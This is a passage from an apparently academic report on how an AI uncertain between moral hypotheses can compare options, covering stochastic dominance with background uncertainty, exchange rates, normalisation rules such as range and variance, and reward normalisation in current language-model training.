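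The theorems need a background that is independent of the simple payoff. In a choice like Act or Wait, both depend on which hypothesis is correct, so they are independent only if the background has the same distribution on both hypotheses once the hypotheses share a scale. An AI can be hugely uncertain on each hypothesis separately without meeting that condition, so its uncertainty alone doesn't guarantee that the theorems apply.

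Dominance also requires comparable levels, and the exchange rate does not fix them. We first set the zero points of A and B so that both backgrounds are centred on zero.

### The condition for dominance

Neither Tarsney nor Pomatto and colleagues address this case, so the condition below and the figures derived from it are this report's own calculations.

Let *p* be the AI's credence in A. Act gains *a* if A is correct and loses *b* if B is correct, both in shared units. The background has density *f* on A and density *g* on B. Now pick any level *x*. If A is correct, Act lifts the overall payoff to *x* or above whenever the background lies in the *a* units below *x*. If B is correct, Act drags the payoff below *x* whenever the background lies in the *b* units above *x*. So Act dominates Wait if, for every *x*,

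*p* · (mass of *f* on [*x* − *a*, *x*]) ≥ (1 − *p*) · (mass of *g* on [*x*, *x* + *b*]),

with a strict inequality for at least one *x*. This is the reasoning behind the Basic Gamble, except that the gains and the losses now draw on different densities.

When the stakes are small compared with the backgrounds, the densities barely change over such short intervals, and the condition becomes

*p* · *a* · *f*(*x*) ≥ (1 − *p*) · *b* · *g*(*x*) for every *x*.

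If *f* and *g* are the same function, they cancel, leaving *p* · *a* ≥ (1 − *p*) · *b*, which is the expected value test. If they differ, the expected gain must exceed the expected loss by a factor of at least the largest value of *g*/*f*.

Integrating either version of the condition over all levels also gives *p* · *a* ≥ (1 − *p*) · *b*, so an option can dominate only if it has the higher expected value at the exchange rate in use. Pomatto and colleagues prove this for a single scale, and this part of their result carries over here.

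### Changing the exchange rate

In the running example, *p* is one half, *a* is 3, and the loss is 1 in B's own units, so *b* is *k* in the units of A. Suppose the background on each hypothesis follows a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1,000 in that hypothesis's own units. Converted to the units of A, B's background has a scale of 1,000*k*. The small-stakes condition simplifies to

3 · *e*^(−|*x*|/1000) ≥ *e*^(−|*x*|/(1000*k*)).

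At *x* = 0 the inequality reduces to 3 ≥ 1, whatever *k* is. Act is therefore always ahead near the middle of the distribution, and Wait can never dominate. If *k* is 1 or less, the right-hand side shrinks at least as fast as the left, and the inequality holds everywhere. If *k* is more than 1, B's tails are thicker than A's, and the right-hand side exceeds the left far enough from zero.

| *k* | Expected advantage of Act | Act falls behind at levels beyond | Chance of a payoff that extreme | Stochastic dominance |
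|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.25 | – | – | Act dominates |
| 1 | 1 | – | – | Act dominates |
| 1.1 | 0.95 | ±12,100 | 0.001% | neither option |
| 2 | 0.5 | ±2,200 | 22% | neither option |
| 5 | −1 | ±1,370 | 51% | neither option |

Act has the higher expected value for every *k* below 3, but dominance requires Act only for *k* up to 1. When *k* is between 1 and 3, an AI that follows Tarsney's rule may choose either option, even if its developers want it to maximise expected value.

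On one scale the cure for this would be more background uncertainty. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2020), in *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, work out exactly how much a gamble needs. They measure the size of a background by the steepest proportional rate at which its density rises, and take the reciprocal. For a Laplace distribution this is simply the scale parameter. They measure the riskiness of a gamble *X* by the number *R* that solves

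E[*e*^(−*X*/*R*)] = 1,

an index that the economists Robert Aumann and Roberto Serrano introduced. If *X* has a positive mean and *R* is no larger than the size of the background, accepting the gamble dominates refusing it. For a fifty-fifty bet that wins $11 or loses $10, a Laplace background with a standard deviation of $156 is enough. Plenty of people with far more at risk in the stock market turn such bets down, and Mu and colleagues conclude that these people must be judging the bet in isolation from their other risks, if they respect dominance at all.

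When *k* is 1, the two backgrounds coincide, and Act amounts to a fifty-fifty bet that wins 3 or loses 1. The riskiness of this bet is about 1.64, so a Laplace scale of 1.64 would be enough for dominance, and the AI's scale is 1,000. But if *k* is 1.01, no scale is enough. Stretching both backgrounds by the same factor leaves B's tails thicker than A's, so Act still falls behind somewhere, though further out. Enough background uncertainty always brings dominance into line with expected value when there is one hypothesis, but it may never do so when there are two.

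The shape of the tails matters more here than it did on one scale. With Cauchy backgrounds, again centred on zero and equally wide in each hypothesis's own units, Act dominates for *k* up to the square root of 3, or about 1.73. More generally, if a bell-shaped background has tails that fall off like |*x*|^(−*n*), the limit is 3^(1/*n*), and the Cauchy distribution has *n* = 2. Tarsney discusses a prior on the volume of the universe with *n* = 5/3, and a background with such tails would give a limit of about 1.93. As *n* gets close to 1, the limit approaches 3, the value of *k* at which the expected values are equal.

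On one scale, switching from Laplace to Cauchy with the same 95% interval made dominance slightly harder to achieve. Here the switch makes it easier, because changing the unit of a power-law distribution like the Cauchy multiplies its far tail by a constant. Changing the unit of an exponential tail like the Laplace's multiplies it by a factor that grows without limit farther out and eventually exceeds any fixed advantage.

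### Are the failures serious?

Some of these shortfalls are hard to take seriously. When *k* is 1.1, Act improves the AI's chance of reaching level 0 by about 1 in 2,000. Act does worst at a level more than 13,000 units from zero, where it reduces the chance of reaching that level by about 1.5 in ten billion. It would be very strange to refuse Act for that reason, but Tarsney's rule permits it. One could amend the rule to ignore tiny shortfalls, but that requires a judgement about how tiny, and dominance was appealing because it needed no such judgement. I would not dismiss the shortfalls when *k* is 2, because the worst is about 1 in 48,000 and over a fifth of the probability lies at levels where Act does worse.

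Mu and colleagues describe one way to get dominance on a single scale despite thin tails. If a person's wealth cannot fall below some floor, as with limited liability, the shape of the lower tail stops mattering, and even a normal background creates dominance once it is wide enough. When *k* is above 1, a floor on value would not make Act dominant, because Act also falls behind at very high levels, so the AI would need a ceiling as well. Baker argues that an agent who is unsure about ethics can't assume a ceiling, since some of the theories she takes seriously set no upper limit on value. On total utilitarianism, for example, each additional happy person improves the world as much as the last.

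### Uncertainty that both hypotheses share

A better way to recover the result is to apply Pomatto and colleagues' theorem, which covers any two gambles with finite means, to the entire payoffs of Act and Wait, including the background peculiar to each hypothesis. If *k* is below 3, Act has the higher mean, so there is some further source of uncertainty, independent of which hypothesis is correct, that will make Act dominate Wait.

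This extra uncertainty must be about something that both hypotheses value equally on the shared scale. Suppose A counts only the welfare of mammals, including humans, while B counts that welfare plus the beauty of landscapes, and a unit of welfare is worth the same on both. The AI's uncertainty about the total welfare of mammals then affects both hypotheses, while its uncertainty about landscapes affects only B.

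We can find how much common uncertainty is needed by keeping the two Laplace backgrounds from the running example as the peculiar parts and adding a common Laplace background. When *k* is 2, Act dominates once the common part has a scale of about 3,200 in the units of A. When *k* is 2.9 and the expected values are nearly equal, the scale must be about 15,000. These requirements are demanding but not absurd, because the peculiar parts also have scales in the thousands.

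So total uncertainty matters less than how much of it the hypotheses share. Most moral theories give welfare some weight, which suggests a fair amount of overlap, but the overlap is lost if B gives welfare twice the weight that A does, because B's uncertainty about welfare is then twice as wide as A's on the shared scale. Pairs that give welfare different weights are common, and the theorem is of little use for them.

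### Moving the levels

Let *k* be 1 again, with no common part, so that Act dominates. Now suppose B values great architecture, which A ignores, and archaeologists find a buried city. Every payoff on B rises by *s*, for both Act and Wait. The expected advantage of Act is still 1, because the increase cancels out.

Dominance is more sensitive because Act's losses now occur around a higher level than its gains, and the ratio *g*/*f* reaches *e*^(*s*/1000). Dominance therefore requires the expected gain to be *e*^(*s*/1000) times the expected loss.

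| Shift in B's background | Gain-to-loss ratio Act needs | Ratio Act has | Stochastic dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | Act dominates |
| 1,000 | 2.72 | 3 | Act dominates |
| 2,000 | 7.39 | 3 | neither option |

The limit is 1,000 times the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1,099, and it is the same for downward shifts and for every *k* below 1. Cauchy backgrounds raise it only to about 1,155. Heavy tails help little against a shift because Act falls behind at some levels close to the peak of B's background.

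Here the buried city changes what the rule requires, even though the AI is exactly as uncertain as before about the value of the world on each hypothesis. This does not happen on one scale. Tarsney points out that moving a single background moves the prospects of all the options identically, and Mu and colleagues' measure of size also ignores where the background is centred. On one scale, facts about the distant past affect the choice only by making the agent more or less uncertain.

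Wilkinson (2022), in *In defence of fanaticism*, argues that people who reject fanaticism must accept, among other unattractive consequences, that their rankings depend on remote events they cannot affect, including events in ancient Egypt. This objection is stronger against dominance with two hypotheses than with one. Tarsney's story about Methuselah makes it plausible that uncertainty about distant value should affect a choice, but it gives no reason to think that a discovery about Egyptian temples, which leaves that uncertainty just as wide, should do so.

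To settle *s* as well as *k*, developers would have to decide whether the world as it stands is better if A is correct or if B is, and by how much. It is hard to know how to begin answering that for, say, utilitarianism and a morality of duties.

### Why a verdict can disappear but not reverse

Even if an AI is unsure about *k* and *s*, Act cannot dominate under one pair of values for them while Wait dominates under another, except in one kind of exact tie.

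Suppose Act dominates for some *k* and *s*. The small-stakes condition holds at every level, including the level where *g* is highest. At that level *f* is no higher than its own maximum, so

*p* · *a* · max *f* ≥ (1 − *p*) · *b* · max *g*.

If Wait dominates for some other *k* and *s*, the same argument gives the opposite inequality. But neither side of the inequality depends on *k* or *s*. A shift moves the peak of *g* without changing its height. Doubling *k* doubles the loss *b* and spreads B's background over twice the width, which halves the height of the peak, so *b* · max *g* stays the same. The inequality therefore has the same direction at every exchange rate and every shift, and only the option corresponding to that direction can ever dominate.

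The proof doesn't cover the case where the two sides are exactly equal, and a reversal is possible there. For instance, with equal credences, equal stakes and equally wide Laplace backgrounds, the small-stakes test favours Act for *k* below 1 and Wait for *k* above 1. The same proof works for large stakes if *a* · max *f* is replaced by the greatest probability that *f* gives to any interval of length *a*, and likewise for *g* and *b*.

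In the running example, Act's side is three times as large as Wait's. Wait has the higher expected value when *k* exceeds 3, but it does not dominate Act however large *k* is. For an AI with a set of admissible exchange rates, this at least means that dominance never requires Act at one rate and Wait at another.

It is worth asking what decides which option can dominate, since the exchange rate doesn't. The peak of a Laplace density is inversely proportional to its scale, so the comparison comes down to

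*p* · (*a* / scale of A's background) against (1 − *p*) · (*b* / scale of B's background),

with each ratio in its own hypothesis's units. Stakes count in proportion to how uncertain the AI is about the value of the world on that hypothesis. If B's background had a scale of 100 in its own units instead of 1,000, the ratios would be 3/1,000 and 1/100. Only Wait could then dominate, and it would do so for *k* of 10 or more.

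A hypothesis with almost no background uncertainty can prevent either option from dominating. Some duty-based hypotheses assign value only to the agent's own conduct, and an AI may know its own record fairly well, so its background uncertainty under them may be small. With *k* equal to 1 and A's background as before, Act dominates only if the scale of B's background lies between about 333 and 1,000. Below 333, Act loses too much near the peak of B's background. Wait doesn't dominate either, because B's tails are too thin to offset Act's gains at extreme levels.

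### Amplified theories

A hypothesis with low credence can swamp the others in two ways. It may attach enormous importance to the choice at hand, or it may assign larger values to everything. Baker calls one theory an "amplification" of another if it gives the same verdicts for the same reasons but multiplies all the other theory's values by a constant. Expected value theory is vulnerable to both kinds of swamping, while dominance treats the two kinds very differently.

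Amplifying B is the same as raising *k*. If the AI has only 1% credence in B, expected value favours Wait once *k* exceeds 297, so a sufficiently amplified B determines the decision. But Wait never dominates, because 0.99 · 3 is far more than 0.01 · 1, so the AI remains free to choose Act.

It no longer has to, though. With Laplace backgrounds, Act stops dominating as soon as *k* exceeds 1, even if the credence in B is one in a million. At low credences Act falls behind only at very extreme levels, but falling behind at any level is enough to break dominance.

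This would be a serious weakness if everyone should give some credence to amplified theories, and Baker argues that we cannot dismiss them. A theory and its amplification give the same verdict in every case and are equally simple, so we can't choose between them in the usual ways. He also argues that we cannot know an amplification is false merely because it is fanatical. Suppose a theory counts as fanatical once its multiplier reaches some threshold. Someone who rejects the theory at the threshold would just as readily have rejected one a ten-millionth below it, wrongly believing it fanatical. Their belief that the first theory is fanatical could therefore too easily have been wrong to count as knowledge.

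If that is right, an AI should give some credence to amplified versions of both A and B, since Baker's argument applies equally to each. Considering amplified versions of B alone would make it seem that dominance almost never requires anything controversial. Suppose the AI spreads its credence over many amplifications of both hypotheses, starting from a baseline where *k* is 1. Act gains three times as much on each version of A as it loses on the equally amplified version of B, and the two versions have equally wide backgrounds. As long as no version of B has more than three times the credence of the matching version of A, the condition holds for every pair, and therefore for all of them together, so Act dominates again.

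An even spread of this kind seems reasonable if nothing distinguishes the amplifications of A from those of B. But we can call two versions "equally amplified" only if we have already compared the unamplified theories, so the argument preserves an assumed exchange rate without justifying it.

### Enormous stakes in a single choice

If *k* stays at 1, the backgrounds are identical. If only the loss on B then increases, a sufficiently large loss can make Wait dominant even when the AI has little credence in B.

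| Loss from Act on B | Expected value favours Wait if credence in B exceeds | Wait dominates if it exceeds | Act dominates if it is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75.04% | 74.96% |
| 100 | 2.91% | 3.06% | 2.77% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.473% | 0.174% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.300% | 0.00001% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 0.300% | practically never |

For small losses the three thresholds nearly coincide. As the loss grows, the threshold for expected value falls towards zero, but the threshold for Wait to dominate never falls below about 0.3%, even if the loss is infinite. This is Tarsney's limit on long shots, with "B is correct" as the unlikely event. At high levels, Act's gain of 3 on A raises the chance of reaching the level by about 0.3% of its original value. For Wait to dominate, the credence in B must be large enough to outweigh this increase.

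Dominance therefore resists swamping in the sense that, below 0.3%, the AI may choose Act no matter how terrible the result would be under B.

However, this protection depends on a fairly narrow background. The threshold is roughly the gain on A divided by the scale of the background. With an interquartile range of a billion lives, which Tarsney considers cautious, a gain of 3 lives on A would give a threshold of about four in a billion. In an example of Baker's, an agent has credence 0.99999 in a moderate theory on which one option is better by 5 units, and 0.00001 in a fanatical theory on which the other is better by almost a million. The fanatical theory's option has the higher expected value, about 15 against 10. If the theories share a Laplace background, that option also dominates once the scale exceeds about 630,000. If the units are lives, dominance would give no protection against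 the fanatical theory to anyone as uncertain about the universe as Tarsney thinks we should be.

### The firefighting robot again

The example of the robot with 99% credence in a utilitarian hypothesis and 1% in a deontological one shows why the kind of swamping matters. Going left was better by 1 on the utilitarian hypothesis, and going right was better by 9,000 on the deontological one. Szabo and colleagues assume that levels, units and zero points are all comparable, so the robot lacks only the backgrounds it needs to test for dominance.

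If both hypotheses have the same Laplace background with a scale of 1,000, going right dominates, as it does at any scale above about 570. The robot then has to follow the hypothesis it almost certainly rejects, because of dominance rather than averaging.

This is a problem for the remedies Szabo and colleagues propose, which replace the average with a more robust statistic, because they protect the robot only if it ignores the rest of the world. They prove that maximising expected choiceworthiness is fanatical to the highest degree they define, and that choosing the option with the highest weighted median is not fanatical at all. But their median covers only the values that the theories assign to the two rooms. If the robot takes the median of the overall payoff, including the background, it will also choose the right-hand room, because a dominant option does at least as well at every point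 of the distribution. Trimmed means have the same problem.

Suppose instead that the deontological hypothesis is simply on a larger scale, with a background 1,000 times as wide as the utilitarian one. If we rescale its units so that the two backgrounds are equally wide, going right is better by only 9 on that hypothesis. Which option can dominate then depends on comparing 0.99 · 1 with 0.01 · 9, so going right can never dominate. Going left doesn't dominate either, because the deontological background has thicker tails. The robot may therefore choose the option that is better on its favoured hypothesis.

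Even if the large numbers do represent the force of an obligation, they don't settle how wide the background is. If every broken obligation in the world counts as a comparable disaster on the hypothesis, its background should be enormous too, since people break obligations constantly and nobody knows how often. If only what the robot does counts, the background may be very narrow, and again neither option dominates. Going right is compulsory only if, on that hypothesis, a single failure to rescue is huge compared with the robot's uncertainty about the value of the world, and that uncertainty is also about as wide as it is for a utilitarian.

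## Exchange rates set by a normalisation rule

If somebody has to pick the exchange rate, that person more or less picks the answer. In the running example, Act has the higher expected value for any *k* below 3 and dominates for any *k* up to 1. A normalisation rule tries to take the decision out of people's hands by computing *k* from the hypotheses' own numbers. It measures how widely the options' values are spread on each hypothesis and rescales the hypotheses until the spreads match. If the spread is *S*(A) on A and *S*(B) on B, each in its own units, then

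*k* = *S*(A) / *S*(B).

### Range, mean-max and variance

The main rules differ only in how they measure the spread of *u*, the value of an option under a given hypothesis, across some set of options.

| Rule | Spread *S* |
|---|---|
| Range (min-max) | max *u* − min *u* |
| Mean-max | max *u* − mean *u* |
| Variance | √ mean of (*u* − mean *u*)² |

Suppose the set contains only Act and Wait. Their values differ by 3 on A and by 1 on B, so each of these spreads is three times as large on A, and *k* is 3 whichever rule you use. The expected advantage of Act is then (3 − 3)/2 = 0.

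Dominance requires a higher expected value, so a tie also rules it out. With the Laplace backgrounds used earlier, Act is ahead within about 1,650 units of zero and behind everywhere else, and about 38% of the probability lies outside that range.

The tie doesn't depend on the numbers 3 and 1. If Act gained 3 million on A, *k* would be 3 million and the options would still tie. When there are only two options, the stakes have no effect under these rules, and the AI chooses whichever option has more credence behind it.

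With more options the rules come apart, and *k* depends on options that nobody would choose.

| Option added (value relative to Wait on A, on B) | *k* by range | *k* by mean-max | *k* by variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0, −5 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.65 |
| −12, 0 | 15 | 18 | 13.7 |
| 0, 0 (a duplicate of Wait) | 3 | 6 | 3 |

Adding the option that is terrible on B makes Act dominant under all three rules, and adding the one that is terrible on A gives Wait the higher expected value. Neither addition should make a difference, because Wait is at least as good as each added option on both hypotheses. Anyone who can add a useless option to the AI's menu can therefore change what the AI does.

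### What a loudness prior leaves out

A hypothesis's loudness depends on both its credence and its range. A prior over preferences gives only the credence, so a normalisation rule is needed to set the range. Fallenstein and Stiennon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose choosing the loudnesses directly, because choosing credence and scale separately is redundant. The range rule is then the special case in which loudness equals credence.

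The same problem arises in training pipelines. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) studies rewards built from a checklist of criteria, each scored by a judge model. A criterion's influence depends on both its assigned weight and how much the judge's score changes when an answer meets the criterion. That change varies between criteria, so two criteria with equal weights may have unequal influence.

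Loudness is enough to compare options by expected value, but not to check for dominance. The loudness of A (measuring ranges over Act and Wait) is 0.75 both when credence in A is ½ and *k* is 1, and when credence in A is ¾ and *k* is 3, so an expected-value maximiser would treat the two cases alike. Act dominates in the first case. In the second, B's background is three times as wide on the shared scale, and Act falls behind at levels more than about 3,300 units from zero. An AI that stores only loudnesses therefore can't check for dominance.

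### The argument for variance

Amartya Sen and Andrew Sepielli both suspected that there was no good reason to prefer one measure of spread to another. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020) reply in *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons* that a normalisation rule should give hypotheses with equal credence equal influence over decisions, which they call the principle of equal say.

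They reject mean-max because it treats mirror-image theories differently. One theory might rate most options about equally good and a few dreadful, while its mirror image rates most about equally bad and a few excellent. The two should count equally, but mean-max stretches the scale of the first, whose average is close to its maximum, and compresses the scale of the second.

One argument against range normalisation uses the example of Sophie, who has 99% credence in a utilitarianism bounded at ten billion happy lives and ten billion lives of agony, and 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying. A murderer at the door asks where her family is. Range normalisation makes a lie as serious as the worst outcome on the utilitarian scale, so she must tell the truth, even if her credence in the ban were only 0.000001%. The ban has this much influence because it puts nearly all options at one end of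 its scale or the other, while nearly all real choices fall within a tiny part of the utilitarian scale.

There are also two formal arguments. One treats each hypothesis as a point whose coordinates are the values it gives the options. In the running example, A is the point (3, 0) and B is (−1, 0). A hypothesis that is indifferent between all options lies on the diagonal and has no influence, so we can measure influence by distance from the diagonal. Straight-line distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal influence means equal variance. But if distance means the largest difference in any one coordinate, the same argument supports the range rule. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord admit that straight-line distance isn't obviously the right choice.

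The other argument borrows the idea of voting power, and it's better. Suppose we know nothing about how the rest of the credence is divided, and we give a hypothesis a sliver *ε* of extra credence. This will switch the choice from *y* to *x* only if the two were almost level, and the chance of that is proportional to

*ε* · |*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*)|.

If the switch happens, the improvement according to that hypothesis is also |*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*)|, so the expected improvement is proportional to the square of the difference. The average squared difference between pairs of options is twice the variance, so equalising variances gives every hypothesis the same expected benefit from a small amount of credence. Somebody who cares only about the chance of a switch would ignore the size of the improvement and equalise the average absolute difference instead.

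This explains where the square comes from, which the geometric argument doesn't. It requires treating the options symmetrically while the rest of the credence is unknown, and it assumes that equal say is worth having. One possible objection is that only people, not theories, can be treated unfairly, and that if a theory attaches little importance to a choice, we should represent it that way. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord disagree among themselves about whether equal say bears on how theories really compare. They think it matters anyway if there is no true comparison, or if following the true one would let a fanatical theory take over.

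### An AI unsure of its own utility function

Stuart Armstrong worked on these rules with the same three philosophers and ended up less convinced. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, he considers an AI with credence in several utility functions. The AI chooses among policies, which are complete plans for what to do in every situation. A policy's value on a hypothesis is the expected utility of following it.

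The range rule uses the gap between the best and worst expected results the AI could bring about. Armstrong finds it odd that the worst policy should matter at all, and worries that counting it invites extortion. He prefers the mean-max rule, which uses the gap between the expected results of acting at random and acting as well as possible, because the job of an agent with one utility function is to move the world from the random result to the best one.

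The range rule has the best formal properties. It gives a utility function and its negative the same scale, and it is unaffected by duplicate policies. Unlike the variance rule, it is also unaffected by distinctions that every hypothesis regards as irrelevant. Suppose everything at stake on hypothesis A depends on how the AI answers a certain letter, which is equally likely to arrive in blue or black ink. A policy must specify an answer for each colour. The best policy gives the best answer to both and the worst policy gives the worst answer to both, so the range is the same as if the ink were always blue. But the variance over policies halves, because the expected utility is now an average of two separate answers, so the variance rule scales A up by about 41%.

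Armstrong rightly calls this "a big worry", since an AI can draw such distinctions without limit. A measure over policies that groups irrelevant variants together would avoid the problem, but the choice of measure would then determine much of what the rule was supposed to determine. All the individual rules he considers, including range, are also sensitive to irrelevant alternatives.

### One rate per choice or one rate for all

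In the table of useless options, the AI computes a new *k* for every choice. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord call this the narrow version of a rule. Under the broad version, the AI computes one *k* over all the choices it might face, with each choice weighted by the AI's prior probability of facing it.

Narrow rules have a serious consistency problem. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord prove that every narrow rule can recommend *y* over *x*, *z* over *y*, and then *x* over *z*. Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts about My Favourite Theory* that variance normalisation, like several other methods that avoid comparing values between theories, can prescribe a series of choices that is worse on every theory than the opposite choices. In a small example of how a narrow rule can do this, an AI has three hypotheses, R, S and T, and receives three offers, each of which it can accept or refuse.

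| | R (credence 0.4) | S (credence 0.3) | T (credence 0.3) | Credence in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First offer | +1 | +1 | −3 | 0.7 |
| Second offer | −3 | +1 | +1 | 0.6 |
| Third offer | +1 | −3 | +1 | 0.7 |
| All three | −1 | −1 | −1 | |

With two options per choice, a narrow rule follows the majority of the credence, so the AI accepts all three offers and ends up worse off on every hypothesis. Fixed exchange rates prevent this, because choices that each raise the same weighted sum can't together leave the AI worse off on every hypothesis.

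Expected value depends on credence and scale only through their product, so computing a new exchange rate for each choice is equivalent to changing the credences for each choice. Szabo and Modgil study systems that deliberately adjust moral credences to the context. They prove that a large class of these systems can fail to prefer an option that every theory ranks higher.

The broad version avoids these problems and lets a choice matter more on one hypothesis than on another. For example, whether to lie can be a minor question for a utilitarian and a grave one for a Kantian. But the broad version is nearly unusable, because you would have to know roughly where each option falls among all the options you might ever face. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord accept this because they are giving a standard of correctness, not a procedure. Yet, as Baker notes, *Moral Uncertainty*, which MacAskill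 and Ord wrote with Bykvist and published in the same year, tentatively prefers the options actually available and limits the variance rule to finite sets of them.

Baker's objection applies to both versions. Someone might split their credence equally between Peter Singer's very demanding view of what we owe the global poor and Dudeism, a joke religion whose main teaching is to take it easy. Normalisation gives the two views equal weight, although it seems obvious that far more is at stake if Singer is right. The broad version lets particular choices differ in importance, but it still treats Dudeism's stakes as equal to Singer's overall. Anyone who shares Baker's intuition believes that there is some fact about how the two compare, and a structural rule will get that fact wrong. Someone who thinks there is no such fact can reject the objection.

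### Narrow normalisation in current training

Developers already use narrow rules on a large scale, because separately trained reward models produce numbers on arbitrary scales. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, train language models on several rewards at once. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and for every reward *r* they compute

(*r* − mean of *r* in the group) / (standard deviation of *r* in the group)

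before adding the rewards together. This is the variance rule with the group of answers as the option set. Their comparison method adds the raw rewards first and normalises only the total. On competition mathematics problems, normalising separately gave up to 6.3% higher accuracy while keeping more of the answers short.

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) does the same over each training batch, to stop any one reward from dominating the rest. *DARC* (2026) standardises scores within each prompt, so it needs all the answers to a prompt before it can score any of them. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026) applies the range rule to the lists of items that a recommender system generates for a single request. One extreme candidate can set the whole scale under this rule, and *Inference-Time Scaling for Joint Audio-Video Generation* (2026) criticises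 it for its sensitivity to outliers.

These systems have the same weakness as the two-option case. In a group of two answers, reward differences of 0.001 and 1 become equally large after normalisation. Normalising rewards separately also changes more than their units. *BalCapRL* (2026) shows that two answers with the same weighted total can receive different training signals afterwards. Liu and colleagues also found that the weights developers assign don't always produce the priorities they intend. If one objective is much easier than the others, the model tends to optimise for it whatever its weight. Their remedy is to withhold the easy reward until the harder one reaches a threshold.

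That remedy comes close to abandoning exchange rates. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) explicitly abandons them, using a planner that ranks moral theories by priority and applies a lower-ranked theory only where the higher-ranked ones don't settle the choice. This works if someone can supply the ranking, but it gives no answer for an AI that has equal credence in A and B and no reason to rank either first.

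Higher accuracy is a good reason to normalise rewards when they all help make a product people want. It is much weaker evidence that normalisation sets the correct exchange rate between two rival accounts of value, because no benchmark measures whether that rate is correct.

### Normalising over the background

All these rules measure spread over options, but one could measure it over the background instead. In the running example, both backgrounds have a scale of 1,000 in their own units, so equalising their spread gives *k* = 1, and Act dominates.

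| What the rule equalises | *k* | Expected advantage of Act | Stochastic dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread across Act and Wait | 3 | 0 | neither option |
| Dispersion of the backgrounds | 1 | 1 | Act dominates |

Both rows have the same credences, stakes and backgrounds, so whether the AI is free to choose or has to choose Act depends only on what the rule normalises over.

The background is the more natural thing to normalise for anyone who wants Tarsney's result to carry over. When the backgrounds have the same shape and centre, equalising their dispersion makes them identical, so for small stakes the two-hypothesis condition for dominance reduces to the expected value test. The previous section showed that, apart from exact ties, only one of the two options can dominate at any exchange rate, and this rule gives that option the higher expected value.

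But it has a drawback of its own, since it amplifies any hypothesis on which the AI is well informed. Suppose B values only the AI's own record of keeping promises, and the AI knows that record so well that the scale of B's background is 10. Then *k* is 100, and one unit lost on B far outweighs the 3 gained on A. The more carefully the AI keeps track of its promises, the more each one counts, and it's hard to see why better record-keeping should have that effect.

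The rate would also change whenever the AI learned something. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord face the same problem with credences over options. They warn that if the rate keeps changing, an agent may have to choose an option knowing that she will regret it once she has chosen, and they propose using the agent's original prior instead. That causes a problem here because dominance depends on the AI's current background. Suppose the AI uses its prior to fix *k* at 1, and astronomers then halve its uncertainty about the value of the world on A. B's tails are now thicker than A's, and Act does worse at levels more than about 1,800 units from zero, so it no longer dominates. The AI therefore cannot have both a stable exchange rate and backgrounds that always match.

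### Heavy tails

The background that Tarsney's argument requires is hard to normalise by its range. Its large tails extend without limit, so it has no best or worst value and its range is infinite. Tarsney mentions the same difficulty in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison* for Sepielli's proposal to equate the best conceivable values of different theories, and likewise the worst, because most forms of consequentialism have neither. Setting upper and lower bounds on value would make the range rule usable, but it would also remove the tails that Tarsney's theorems need.

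The variance is finite for a Laplace background, whose standard deviation is about 1.41 times its scale, but infinite for a Cauchy background and for the cosmological prior that Tarsney uses to defend heavy tails. If an AI estimated the standard deviation by sampling from either of the latter two, its estimate would keep growing as it drew more samples, so its exchange rate would never settle.

The interquartile range is a possible substitute because it is finite for any distribution, but it matches only the width of the middle half of each distribution. For two Laplace or two Cauchy backgrounds of equal width, it gives *k* = 1, and Act dominates in both cases.

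If the backgrounds differ in shape, that may not be enough. Suppose A's background is the usual Laplace distribution and B's is a Cauchy distribution with the same interquartile range, both centred on zero. Act is ahead within about 5,250 units of zero and behind beyond that, where roughly 4% of the probability lies. No other exchange rate helps, because a Cauchy tail, however much you shrink it, eventually exceeds any exponential one. Wait can't dominate either, since it is always behind near the middle. If we swap the backgrounds, so that A has the Cauchy, Act dominates. So whether dominance is possible can depend on which hypothesis has the heavier tails, and the AI will know very little about that.

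There is also no special reason to use the middle half. Matching the middle 95% of the same two distributions would make *k* about 0.34 instead of 1.

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord mention that one can also set the mean of every hypothesis to zero, which turns its values into standard scores. They treat this as only a convenience, but the distance between the means matters for dominance, as in the example of the buried city.

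Setting the medians equal (a Cauchy distribution has no mean) would close the gap. But this assumes that the world as the AI expects to find it is equally good on A and on B, which is strange if most lives are worth living on A and most are not on B. The AI would also have to decide whether to match the medians again after each discovery. If it does, finding a buried city no longer affects its choice, but its comparison of levels changes every time it learns something. If it doesn't, the discovery can still destroy dominance. The AI could instead match the two backgrounds percentile by percentile, but this would mean giving up units altogether.

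### Fixing the rate from shared content

A different approach looks at what the hypotheses are about. Tarsney develops a case like the earlier one about welfare and beauty. His agent, Clara, divides her credence between a theory that values only pleasure and one that values beauty too. Take a unit of pleasure, a hedon, and define an aestheton as the amount of beauty that is worth one hedon on the second theory. If her credence in the first theory is *p*, the expected value of an option is

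hedons + (1 − *p*) · aesthetons.

Nobody had to choose a measure of spread. The second theory contains a rate between beauty and pleasure, and both theories agree about pleasure.

Act and Wait fit this pattern if Act produces 3 hedons and destroys 4 aesthetons' worth of landscape. Act is then better than Wait by 3 on the first theory and worse by 1 on the second. Here *k* is 1, so with equal credences Act's expected advantage is 3 − ½ · 4 = 1. Normalising over the two options would give *k* = 3 and a tie, which seems plainly wrong when both theories agree on what a hedon is worth.

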